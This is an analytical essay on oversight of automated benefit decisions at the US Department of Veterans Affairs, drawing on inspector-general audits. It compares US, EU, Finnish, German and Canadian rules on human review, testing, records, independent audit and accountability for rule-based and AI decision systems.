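The Department of Veterans Affairs' *PACT Act 701(b) 5-Year IT Modernization Plan* (March 28, 2023) includes a table showing where it addresses each principle. For the two principles on human involvement, the table lists sections about tools that help staff. In one of these sections, software uses fixed rules to propose a decision, and a claims processor then reviews the information. According to an appendix, the processor has full discretion to accept or change the automated results.

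Those passages describe disability claims. VA OIG found that neither the plan nor its December 2024 supplement disclosed that software granted some survivors' claims without human involvement.

The plan did contain hints of the survivors' software. It cited as a success a process that automatically pays surviving spouses after the VA learns of a veteran's death. In fiscal year 2021 the VA paid $151 million in burial benefits and made more than 19,700 burial allowance payments within a day of learning of the death. But the plan presented the process as automation that assists employees. A technical appendix mentioned a nightly "Pension Automation" job without explaining what it does. Only a reader who already knew about the software would have been likely to recognize it.

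Ray Tellez, an acting VBA official for automated benefits, told two House subcommittees that the VA could pay Dependency and Indemnity Compensation without an application if its systems already held the spouse's information and the spouse was eligible (*Statement of Mr. Ray Tellez*, 2023). The VA had also made more than 206,000 month-of-death and burial payments without applications since 2014.

So the VA had not concealed automatic payments to survivors. But when Tellez turned to claims that begin with an application, he described automation as a goal that would streamline evidence gathering. Three years earlier, the VA had begun phasing in software that decided such claims.

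VBA consulted the lawyers again about the plan, but its response to the audit did not disclose what they said. The inspector general had asked only whether the plan complied with section 701(b), so the VA might resolve the matter by sending Congress a fuller description, without reviewing more claims.

Making the principles binding would not guarantee useful review either, because Section 701(b) does not define "intermediation" or list what an official must check. In a sense, the authorizer in Philadelphia was also an intermediary when he or she approved about 300 disability decisions without opening a document.

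### Rules that apply only to AI

The White House budget office's 2025 memorandum to federal agencies on AI, M-25-21, classifies AI as "high-impact" when its output is a principal basis for a decision with a legal or other significant effect on someone. It presumes that AI used to decide requests for critical federal benefits is high-impact, whether or not an official oversees it.

Agencies had until April 2026 to adopt minimum safeguards for such systems or stop using them. Before using a system, they must test it and assess its likely effects, and someone in the agency who did not help develop the system must review that assessment. Once the system is running, they must monitor it for harm and for changes in the system, its data or its circumstances. They must also train the operators, provide suitable human oversight and, when appropriate, let people appeal to a person.

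The monitoring duty could have helped with the VA's burial software, which kept applying the old rules after Congress widened eligibility. But the memorandum's definition of AI excludes systems "whose behavior is defined only by human-defined rules." People wrote the rules for both the burial and the survivors' software, so the memorandum's safeguards probably do not apply to most of what those systems do.

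The survivors' software might still be covered in part, because it reads scanned death certificates and applications before it applies its rules. Programs that read scanned text often use machine learning, and the memorandum's definition of an AI system includes larger systems with AI built into them. The VA could answer that the rules, rather than the text reader, are the principal basis for each grant. VA OIG did not report which technology reads the documents, so neither argument can be shown to be better.

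If the VA is right, a language model that drafts recommendations for officials could need more safeguards than a rule-based program that grants claims by itself. The memorandum also lets an agency's chief AI officer waive a safeguard that would increase risk overall or create an unacceptable obstacle to critical work, and it largely exempts small, temporary pilots.

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 classes AI as high-risk if public authorities use it to assess whether people qualify for essential benefits, or to grant, reduce, revoke or reclaim those benefits. Developers of such systems must manage risks, use suitable data, keep technical records and build in automatic logs. Public authorities must assess a system's effects on fundamental rights before using it, and must assign trained people to oversee it.

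The EU AI Act requires the people overseeing an automated benefit system to be able to understand its limits, avoid relying on it too much, and override or stop it. The act does not require them to approve every decision about a benefit. The EU postponed these rules from August 2, 2026, to December 2, 2027.

The AI Act defines AI by its ability to infer how to produce an output, and its preamble excludes systems that only carry out rules written by people. A European copy of the survivors' software would therefore probably fall outside the high-risk rules, unless its text reader made them apply. The act also exempts some AI that performs a narrow or preparatory task, if it does not profile people. An agency might claim this exemption for a tool that gathers evidence, although the VA's blood pressure summaries showed that an omission at that stage can lead to a wrong decision.

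Stricter rules for AI are reasonable, because its errors can be harder to trace than those caused by a faulty fixed rule. But a law limited to AI would have covered none of the 121 million automated decisions that Swedish agencies reported for 2019.

### The European right to a human decision

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects on them. This applies to both fixed rules and AI, and the article does not distinguish between granting and refusing a benefit.

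The right does not apply when the automated decision is necessary for a contract, when the person explicitly consents, or when a law authorizes the decision and protects the person's rights and interests. Benefit agencies mainly need the third exception, so national legislators have to decide which safeguards are suitable, and they have chosen different ones.

Article 22 of the GDPR does not apply if an official really makes the decision. European data protection authorities have advised that a token gesture is not enough, and that the official must have the authority and competence to change the result. In a 2023 case about SCHUFA, a German credit-scoring company, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that calculating a person's score can itself be an automated decision if a lender draws heavily on it when deciding whether to offer a contract.

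That reasoning might extend to some tools whose output benefit officials follow almost automatically, although a summary of medical evidence is less like a decision than a credit score is. The ruling at least makes it harder for an agency to avoid Article 22 by having a person approve automated decisions in name only.

Article 22 is limited as a way of finding errors because it protects one person at a time and does not require an agency to test its rules or check a sample of decisions. Other parts of the regulation require accurate data and an impact assessment for risky processing, but an agency could still miss an incomplete letter sent with a correct payment.

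### Finland's conditions for deciding without an official

Finland's 2023 law sets out in more detail how an agency must control its software. Before it passed, Finnish agencies had been automating decisions for years without a general law allowing it. In 2019 the parliamentary ombudsman found that the tax authority's automated decisions were unlawful because they had no legal basis, which increased the pressure on the government to legislate.

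According to *Automated decision-making*, a page by the Finnish pension insurer Varma, Finland's parliament approved new rules on automated decisions in February 2023, and they took effect on May 1, with 18 months for existing systems to comply. The rules are in two general laws, one on administrative procedure and one on how public bodies manage information.

These requirements apply when software decides a case and no person reviews and approves the decision. An agency may use software this way only if no part of the case needs case-by-case judgment, or if an official has already dealt with the parts that do. People must write the software's rules in advance, based on the law. In practice, this excludes machine learning from making the decision itself.

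A case can qualify if the answer follows clearly from the law and the facts. It can also qualify if the law leaves room for interpretation but the agency has an established practice of deciding cases with certain features the same way. The second kind of case is riskier, because a long-standing practice may rest on a shared mistake, like the one many VA staff made about painful joints.

Finnish law also lets software decide a person's case only if that person can ask the agency for a full correction. This condition does not apply when the software approves a claim and nobody else is affected. If two women each claimed to be a veteran's surviving spouse, for example, an agency could not use this exemption to grant one claim, because doing so would affect the other woman.

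The exemption makes sense when a claimant gets everything she asked for, but not when a grant in effect refuses part of her claim. The two cases can be hard to tell apart. If the application form never asked for a start date, a widow whose payments began too late might appear to have received everything she claimed.

Agencies can be more cautious than the law requires. The Finnish Centre for Pensions uses software to issue certificates showing which country's social security covers a person who works abroad. Its staff make all refusals and handle every request for correction. The Legal Register Centre, the Finnish Ministry of Justice's registry agency, does allow automated refusals, and its *Automated decision-making* explains that people who receive one can apply for a review.

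### How Finland applies the law to employment statements

Finnish law requires an agency to make a "deployment decision" before it introduces an automated procedure. In October 2024 Finland's KEHA Centre approved software to issue employment statements, which benefit authorities use to decide whether a jobseeker can receive unemployment benefit. *Automated decision-making* (2024) is the published deployment decision.

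The software issues statements at the start and end of a job search. The online form informs jobseekers at the outset that software may decide the matter. The software then applies its rules and sends certain cases to an official, for instance when the jobseeker's answers conflict with other information the authorities hold. An official also reads anything jobseekers write in their own words when invited to comment. The finished statement must disclose that software produced it and give the address of the deployment decision.

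Behind this procedure are several duties for the agency:

- It must document the software's rules, including how the software gives reasons for a decision or why it can leave them out.
- It has to test the procedure and plan how to monitor its quality and correct errors.
- It must name the people responsible for quality and for handling errors.
- For at least five years after a case closes, it must be able to show which rules decided the case and where an official took part.

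These duties address several faults in the VA's survivors' program. Under the first, VBA would have had to write down how its letters present favorable findings, or why they could omit them. A lawyer could then have compared that document with the notice law without opening a claim. When a VBA analyst reported the incomplete evidence lists in April 2020, a named person would have been responsible for the error. The stored rules would also have helped staff find earlier claims with the same fault.

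None of this ensures that the person responsible will recognize a fault. The KEHA Centre says in its published decision that it has tested the procedure thoroughly and monitors it systematically, but gives no test results, error rate or number of cases to be checked. It lists the documents that contain its rules and quality plans, but readers cannot judge from the decision whether the plans are any good.

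The appeal condition also works indirectly here, because a jobseeker cannot appeal against an employment statement. They can ask the employment authority to reconsider it, or wait for the benefit decision and appeal against that. The KEHA Centre considers this sufficient, but it may be slow for someone who needs the money.

Nobody can appeal against a deployment decision itself, but the Finnish Centre for Pensions notes that a person can challenge it, and the documents behind it, when appealing an individual case. The centre made its deployment decision in September 2024, ten years after it began to automate certificates.

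The Finnish patent and registration office (PRH) explains on its website that these rules do not cover software that drafts a decision for an official to approve. An agency could therefore avoid the testing and documentation duties by having an official approve each draft, even if that official approves nearly all of them in seconds. Such approval is often not a real check, although the law treats it as one.

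### Random checks of German tax cases

Since 2017, Germany's Fiscal Code has let tax offices issue fully automated assessments if there is no reason for an official to handle the case. Taxpayers must be able to create such a reason by writing an explanation in a designated field of the tax return. Finland's general rules leave it to each agency whether to offer a similar option.

When tax offices use risk management software to pick out returns that need attention, the Fiscal Code requires officials to comprehensively examine a sufficient number of randomly selected cases. Officials must also examine the cases that the software flags, and be able to pick out others themselves. The tax authorities must regularly check whether the system is achieving its aims.

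The random cases are especially valuable because an official examines the whole return, including the parts that the software rated as safe. They can reveal errors in the rules and false statements by taxpayers that the risk software missed. The tax office can also compare them with its other checks to judge how well it targets those checks.

The code does not define a "sufficient" number, so a tax office could choose too few cases to find less common faults. Outsiders may be unable to check whether the number is adequate, because the code forbids publishing details of the risk system if doing so could endanger equal and lawful taxation. This secrecy makes sense for the criteria that flag suspicious returns, since tax evaders could use them, but it is less convincing for the total number of random checks.

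German law does not impose the same duty on benefit agencies. Its general rules for social benefits allow fully automated decisions when there is no reason for an official to handle the case, but the agency must consider relevant facts the claimant provides that the automated process would miss. This requirement helps claimants who know which facts matter, while a random check would also help those who don't.

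Finnish Customs sends its staff some cases that software could decide, selecting them both by risk criteria and at random. Tax and customs offices have reason to do this because people may understate what they owe. Benefit agencies have a similar reason, and they also need to find claimants who received too little.

### Canada's levels of impact

Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making, which took effect in 2019, requires more review when the possible harm is greater. It applies to federal systems that assist or replace an official's judgment, whether they use fixed rules or machine learning. It therefore covers the decision support that Finland's rules leave out and the simple software that the EU's AI Act leaves out.

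Before using a system, a department answers a questionnaire about matters such as the kind of decision, the data and the possible effects on people's rights, health and finances. The score places the system in one of four levels. Level I covers decisions that have little effect and that the department can easily reverse, and Level IV covers those with very serious, irreversible effects.

Software may decide without an official at Levels I and II, but a person must make the final decision at Levels III and IV. Review by outside or independent experts begins at Level II and becomes more demanding at Level IV. Duties at every level include testing before launch and monitoring the results.

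A department also earns points on the questionnaire for safeguards such as consultation and data checks. If it earns at least 80 percent of the available points, it can deduct 15 percent from its impact score, which could move a system near the boundary to a lower level that requires less review. This rewards good preparation, but it treats the decision as less important because safeguards exist, even though the claimant loses just as much if they fail.

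The department fills in the questionnaire itself, so it could underestimate the harm. Grants are probably the hardest to score. An official could describe a survivor's grant as favorable and easy to reverse, or as a monthly income that the survivor will depend on for years. The directive requires the department to publish its answers, which at least lets others dispute them.

### A person in each case or control of the system

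The table compares how far each set of rules relies on an official in the individual case.

| Rules | Decisions or systems covered | Must an official take part in each decision? | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| PACT Act, section 701(b) | VBA's claims systems | Yes in principle, but probably not as a binding duty | Does not define what the official must check |
| M-25-21 | High-impact AI in US federal agencies | No, but oversight must be suitable | Excludes systems with only human-written rules |
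| EU AI Act | High-risk AI, including AI that decides benefits | No, but people must be able to intervene | Excludes systems with only human-written rules |
| Article 22 | Fully automated decisions with significant effects | Yes, unless an exception applies | Does not require testing or sampling |
| Finland's 2023 law | Decisions that no official approves | No, if the case needs no judgment | Leaves out drafts that officials approve |
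| German Fiscal Code | Automated tax assessments | Only in selected cases | Does not set the number of random checks |
| Canadian directive | Federal systems that assist or replace officials | Only at the two higher levels | Relies on the department's own scoring |

The best argument for involving an official in every case is that some cases include facts the rule-writers did not foresee, such as a cause of death that only resembles a service-connected disease. Claimants may also feel that the state owes them a decision by someone who can understand their explanation, even if software would usually reach the same answer. This second argument is moral, so showing that software makes few errors would not refute it.

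A rule that a person must review each decision is easy to state, and a legislator can ask whether the agency follows it. But an official's name on a decision is weak evidence of review, as the VA's experience with hurried approvals shows. A law that requires human review should therefore also require the agency to give the reviewer enough time, the original documents and the power to disagree. This would be expensive in programs with millions of decisions.

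Legislators may also want officials involved for reasons other than accuracy. The PACT Act's list includes protecting VBA's workforce, which is a legitimate aim but not a reason to think claimants will get better decisions.

Rules that require control of the system are well suited to faults that recur across cases, whereas an official who spots an omission in one file may correct only that file. Such control also covers claimants who have no reason to complain, and an agency can afford it even in a very large program.

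The weakness is that the agency usually checks its own work. The Veterans Benefits Administration could have satisfied a law that requires only a quality plan, even though its reviewers missed the faults in most of the letters.

Rules that give claimants a remedy do not solve this problem when a claim is approved. M-25-21 provides for appeals against negative effects, Finland's appeal condition exempts approved claims, and Canada's duty to explain individual decisions applies mainly to denials. The US notice law is unusual in requiring the letter to include favorable findings even when the claimant wins.

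A law could address the gap in VBA's checks by requiring both Germany's random examinations and Finland's documentation and testing. Officials who compared whole decisions and letters with the law, not just with the agency's checklist, would soon have noticed that favorable findings were missing.

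## Who answers when an automated decision was not properly checked

Rules about testing, records and review have little force unless someone must answer for breaking them. Cobbe and colleagues use the scholar Bovens's definition of accountability, in which a person or organization explains its conduct to a forum, such as a court, an auditor or the public. The forum must be able to discuss the explanation and impose consequences, such as legal remedies or correcting a faulty process. For benefit decisions, accountability therefore means a named body must explain a decision, answer questions about it and correct errors.

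Federal law makes the Secretary of Veterans Affairs responsible for notifying claimants, so someone has always been formally accountable for the letters to survivors. But a Secretary cannot follow every defect in every program, and nobody lower in the department seems to have had to justify leaving a defect unfixed.

### The defect report of April 2020

The clearest example is from April 2020, when a VBA analyst reported that evidence lists were incomplete and the Pension and Fiduciary Service closed the report the same month without changing anything. VA OIG concluded that the service thought it was enough to list the death certificate in the decision and the application in the letter.

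That reasoning had some support in the VA's manual, which doesn't require a letter to repeat evidence listed in the decision if the claimant receives both. But if one document lists the application and the other lists the death certificate, a survivor may still not learn which proof of marriage the software relied on. VA OIG does not mention any legal review before the service closed the report.

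In March 2025, almost five years later, the service's staff agreed with the auditors about the evidence lists. VBA then aimed to finish its corrections by the end of October 2026. If the software kept granting claims at the audited year's pace, it would have issued about 13,000 more decisions with faulty lists in those 19 months.

### How the VA divided the work

The inspector general's audits of survivors' and burial claims describe at least six offices with a part in the automation.

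| Task | Office |
|---|---|
| Writing the rules and reviewing the results | Pension and Fiduciary Service |
| Writing the code | Office of Information and Technology |
| Helping to submit and rank requests for changes | Office of Business Integration |
| Advising on new laws | Office of General Counsel |
| Deciding claims the software cannot grant | Philadelphia Pension Management Center |
| Overseeing the Philadelphia center's work | Office of Field Operations |

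The Pension and Fiduciary Service had too much power over checking its own work, because it wrote the rules, chose the questions on the checklist and decided whether a reported fault needed repair. Its checklist mostly measured whether the software did what the service had designed it to do, and its reviews after enhancements led to no recommendations in the audited year. But the service had too little power over repairs, because it depended on programmers in another office to make them.

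The burial software left out decisions on transportation costs, which was a fault of this second kind. An analyst told the VA Office of Inspector General that the service had identified the need for a change in August 2022, so by December 2024 about nine quarterly planning rounds had passed without a repair. Claimants kept receiving incomplete letters, yet each office could claim it had done its part.

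Sharing a task between offices did not always produce a second check either. Congress passed the law that widened burial benefits two years before it took effect. The service and the VA's lawyers both reviewed the law, but neither noticed how many more people would qualify for transportation costs.

### Claimants and staff as quality controllers

Claimants may report a fault that an agency misses. But survivors who had won their claims had little reason to complain, and the letters were too vague to show what the VA had considered.

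The Finnish researchers Esko and Koulu warn against relying on complaints. The University of Helsinki's *Digital administration turns citizens into quality controllers* describes their study of all the statements submitted while Finland was drafting its law on automated decisions. The researchers found that the statements mostly took the authorities' point of view and that citizens' views were conspicuously absent. Yet automated administration may depend on citizens to report its faults, which would make them responsible for the whole system as well as for their own rights.

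Esko asks how people can know when to complain if they do not understand how the agency reached its decision. People also tend to trust computers, so they may hesitate to challenge an automated decision. The researchers present this as a risk and did not count complaints, but appeals resolved only about 7 percent of Michigan's fraud cases, which supports their concern.

People who do want to object face other obstacles. Lyons, Velloso and Miller (2021), in *Conceptualising Contestability*, cite reports that US states using algorithms failed to tell people about decisions, explain them adequately or say how to appeal. Going to court takes money, time and legal knowledge. They analyzed 65 submissions, mostly from universities and companies, on a proposed Australian framework for AI ethics. The submissions generally treated the right to contest a decision as a protection for the individual,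 which is a different purpose from quality control because an agency can correct one widow's letter after she complains and leave the template unchanged.

Complaints are still worth collecting, because claimants know facts that the agency doesn't. The Australian students affected by Robodebt knew when their jobs had ended. An agency should investigate complaints as possible signs of a wider fault, but it should not treat a lack of complaints as evidence that its decisions are correct.

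At a House hearing in July 2026, Representative Nikki Budzinski said faulty tools had made VA claims examiners feel more like an "unpaid software tester," FedScoop reported. Budzinski also said the VA punishes employees who miss production targets. Stopping to report a fault takes time that examiners need to meet those targets. In the survivors' program, most automated grants had no examiner who could have noticed a fault.

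### A named official with the power to act

The simplest remedy is to name an official who answers for each automated program, as Finnish law requires. Such an official would have had to sign and give reasons for the decision to close the April 2020 report.

The main objection is what researchers call the problem of many hands. Hirvonen (2023), in *Just accountability structures*, explains that people from several organizations may build and use a system, which makes it hard to trace a harm to any one of them. A named official could take the blame for a programming queue that someone else controls. Officials also leave, and although VA OIG addressed both audits to the under secretary for benefits, a different official was carrying out that job's duties each time. An agency should therefore assign responsibility to a post and require whoever holds it to take over unresolved defects.

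The official also needs a way to act before the programmers are free. Suppose staff needed ten minutes to add the favorable findings to a letter by hand. Correcting the roughly 7,200 letters from the audited year would have taken about 1,200 hours, less than one full-time employee works in a year. Each survivor might have waited a little longer but would have received a lawful letter.

### Records that somebody uses

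To reconstruct a decision, an agency needs the extracted data, the version of the rules and the names of the people who approved them. It should also keep the reason for closing each defect report. Because the VA had kept its tracking records, auditors could work out years later why the service had taken no action.

Keeping everything would be a mistake, because survivors' files contain medical and family information and, as Cobbe and colleagues warn, indiscriminate recording raises concerns about privacy and surveillance. They propose keeping information that is relevant, accurate, proportionate and comprehensible to the people who will review it. A programmer may need the code that read a death certificate, while a judge may only need to know which disease the code identified.

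Records are also useful only if someone reads them. VBA's rating software had tools for examining officials' overrides, but regional managers and quality teams were not using them, and some staff did not know they existed, according to FedScoop. The tools were also slow and difficult to use. An agency that pays for detailed records should therefore assign someone to read them, such as a lawyer from outside the program who regularly examines every defect report that the program closed without making a change.

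### Reviewers who did not write the rules

VBA already accepts part of the case for independent review. Since 2018, its reviewers have not assessed colleagues in their own office. But the team that reviews automated survivors' and burial claims belongs to the service that writes the rules.

One dispute involved an estimated 900 burial claims in which applicants answered "no" when the form asked whether they were responsible for transportation costs, but enclosed a funeral bill showing they had incurred them. These costs totaled about $476,000. One section of the VA's manual let staff treat the bill as a claim, while another told them to deny payment.

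Service staff relied on the form. One chief told the auditors that the form took precedence because the software read it first, and another pointed out that the software could not read the bill. Staff were therefore interpreting the manual against claimants because of a limitation of the software. But a manager in Philadelphia would have paid because the evidence showed the expense.

In November 2024 the service rejected the auditors' view that these cases were errors. A month later it told pension centers that such a bill could count as a claim after all, but maintained that its earlier answer had followed the policy in force at the time. Reviewers from outside the service would have had less reason to defend that policy and might have asked the lawyers to resolve the contradiction sooner.

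Independent review has drawbacks. Outside reviewers would need time to learn the system, and the in-house team did find the missing burial decisions. Independent reviewers are also not always strict, especially if their findings lower an accuracy rate that the agency reports to Congress, as happened at the Board of Veterans' Appeals. A reasonable compromise would keep the in-house team but have someone outside the service approve its checklist and any decision to leave a legal fault uncorrected.

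### Separate error rates

Publishing separate error rates for software and staff would let Congress and claimants see where problems were growing. The VA's figures on missing evidence in disability claims combine the two and, as KSL notes, count an error only if the veteran appeals.

A single accuracy rate for automated claims could still hide a serious fault. Pension and Fiduciary Service staff told the auditors that their automation had to meet the same national goals as other claims. For fiscal year 2024, 93 percent accuracy counted as "fully successful" and 94 percent as "outstanding." Suppose 6 percent of surviving spouses qualify for the extra amount for a caregiver, and the software never pays it but makes no other errors. It would be rated "outstanding" at 94 percent while underpaying every spouse in that group.

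The agency should therefore publish separate results for different kinds of claim and fault. This would cost more, because each result needs a large enough sample. The figures could also mislead readers who compared software with staff directly, since software usually gets the easier claims. Managers could improve a published rate by removing questions from the checklist, though publishing the checklist with the results would make that easier to notice.

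### Outside audit

The inspector general compared decisions and letters with the law and found what VBA's own reviews had missed. But the audit began more than four years after the VA started phasing in the software, and took another 15 months. An inspector general cannot examine every automated program this closely every year.

Auditors also cannot order an agency to act on their findings. FedScoop reports that the inspector general shared the findings on overrides with VBA during 2025, but VBA had not changed its policy by December. VBA acted much faster on survivors' claims by removing the long-form narrative rule, perhaps because that was easier than rewriting the software.

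Even when an agency accepts every recommendation, some claimants may get nothing. The burial audit estimated that about 1,300 claims for transportation costs had gone unpaid, which cost claimants $743,000. VBA had corrected the errors in the auditors' sample by the end of January 2025. The VA Office of Inspector General recommended correcting the manual and updating the software to match it. Neither recommendation required VBA to find and pay the other claimants. Auditors could address this by recommending a search for past cases whenever they find a rule defect that cost people money.

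Closing a recommendation does not always give the public an answer either. On July 8, 2026, VA OIG closed its recommendation that VBA consult the lawyers about the plan sent to Congress, but its page on the audit does not include the lawyers' conclusion.

### Learning from errors or punishing them

Finland's constitution makes civil servants personally responsible for the lawfulness of their actions, and anyone they harm can ask for them to be punished. Hirvonen, a legal scholar, worries that the threat of punishment will discourage officials from talking openly about mistakes and near misses in automated systems.

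The argument draws on research in other fields. A study of British train companies suggested that a culture of blame made frontline staff reluctant to report incidents. In medicine, fear of lawsuits limits discussion of errors. Punishing whoever was closest to an accident can also leave its other causes in place. If the VA had disciplined one programmer over the survivors' letters, the rules and the checklist would still have been wrong.

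Hirvonen favors what safety researchers call a "just culture," which gives people clear duties but protects them when they report problems. EU aviation law follows this approach by barring employers from penalizing staff because of what they report, except for willful misconduct or serious disregard of an obvious risk. Hirvonen also wants public bodies to share information about faults so that others can avoid them.

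This could help with faults that do little harm in each case, such as missing favorable findings. Hirvonen criticizes the draft EU AI Act's reporting duties for focusing on serious single events, because an automated system may cause small harms that add up across many people.

Hirvonen does not propose abolishing personal responsibility, and thinks it is too early to copy flight safety rules directly. Officials exercise public power over citizens, who are entitled to hold them to account.

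Critics can reply that defects go unfixed if leaving them has no consequences. Hirvonen cites a review by Wieringa, which warns that accountability without consequences can turn into "virtue-washing," a display of good intentions. The VA's experience considerably strengthens this reply. An analyst reported the missing evidence, and reviewers twice reported the missing burial decisions. Other employees may have kept quiet about faults that nobody has found, but a safer way to report would have changed little in these cases, because the office in charge already had the information.

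The consequence could fall on the program instead of an employee. Hirvonen suggests that removing dangerous systems from use might improve safety more than fines would. An agency could set a deadline for fixing each legal fault and send the affected claims to staff if the programmers missed it.

Shutting down the whole system over a badly worded letter would also hurt claimants, who could lose much of the improvement in processing times. The VA reported that processing times for burial claims fell from 75 days in 2019 to 38 by June 2023, after automation began, although the auditors did not verify those figures. The agency should stop only the faulty part, for instance by sending claims that mention pulmonary hypertension to staff or by having someone complete the letters by hand.

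Officials who conceal a fault, such as the one who intentionally misled the ombudsman's inquiry into Robodebt, would still deserve punishment. The staff who closed the April 2020 report would not have been punished if they had misread the law in good faith. But once someone corrected them, the service would have had to repair the evidence lists by a fixed date or stop the software from issuing decisions without a proper list.
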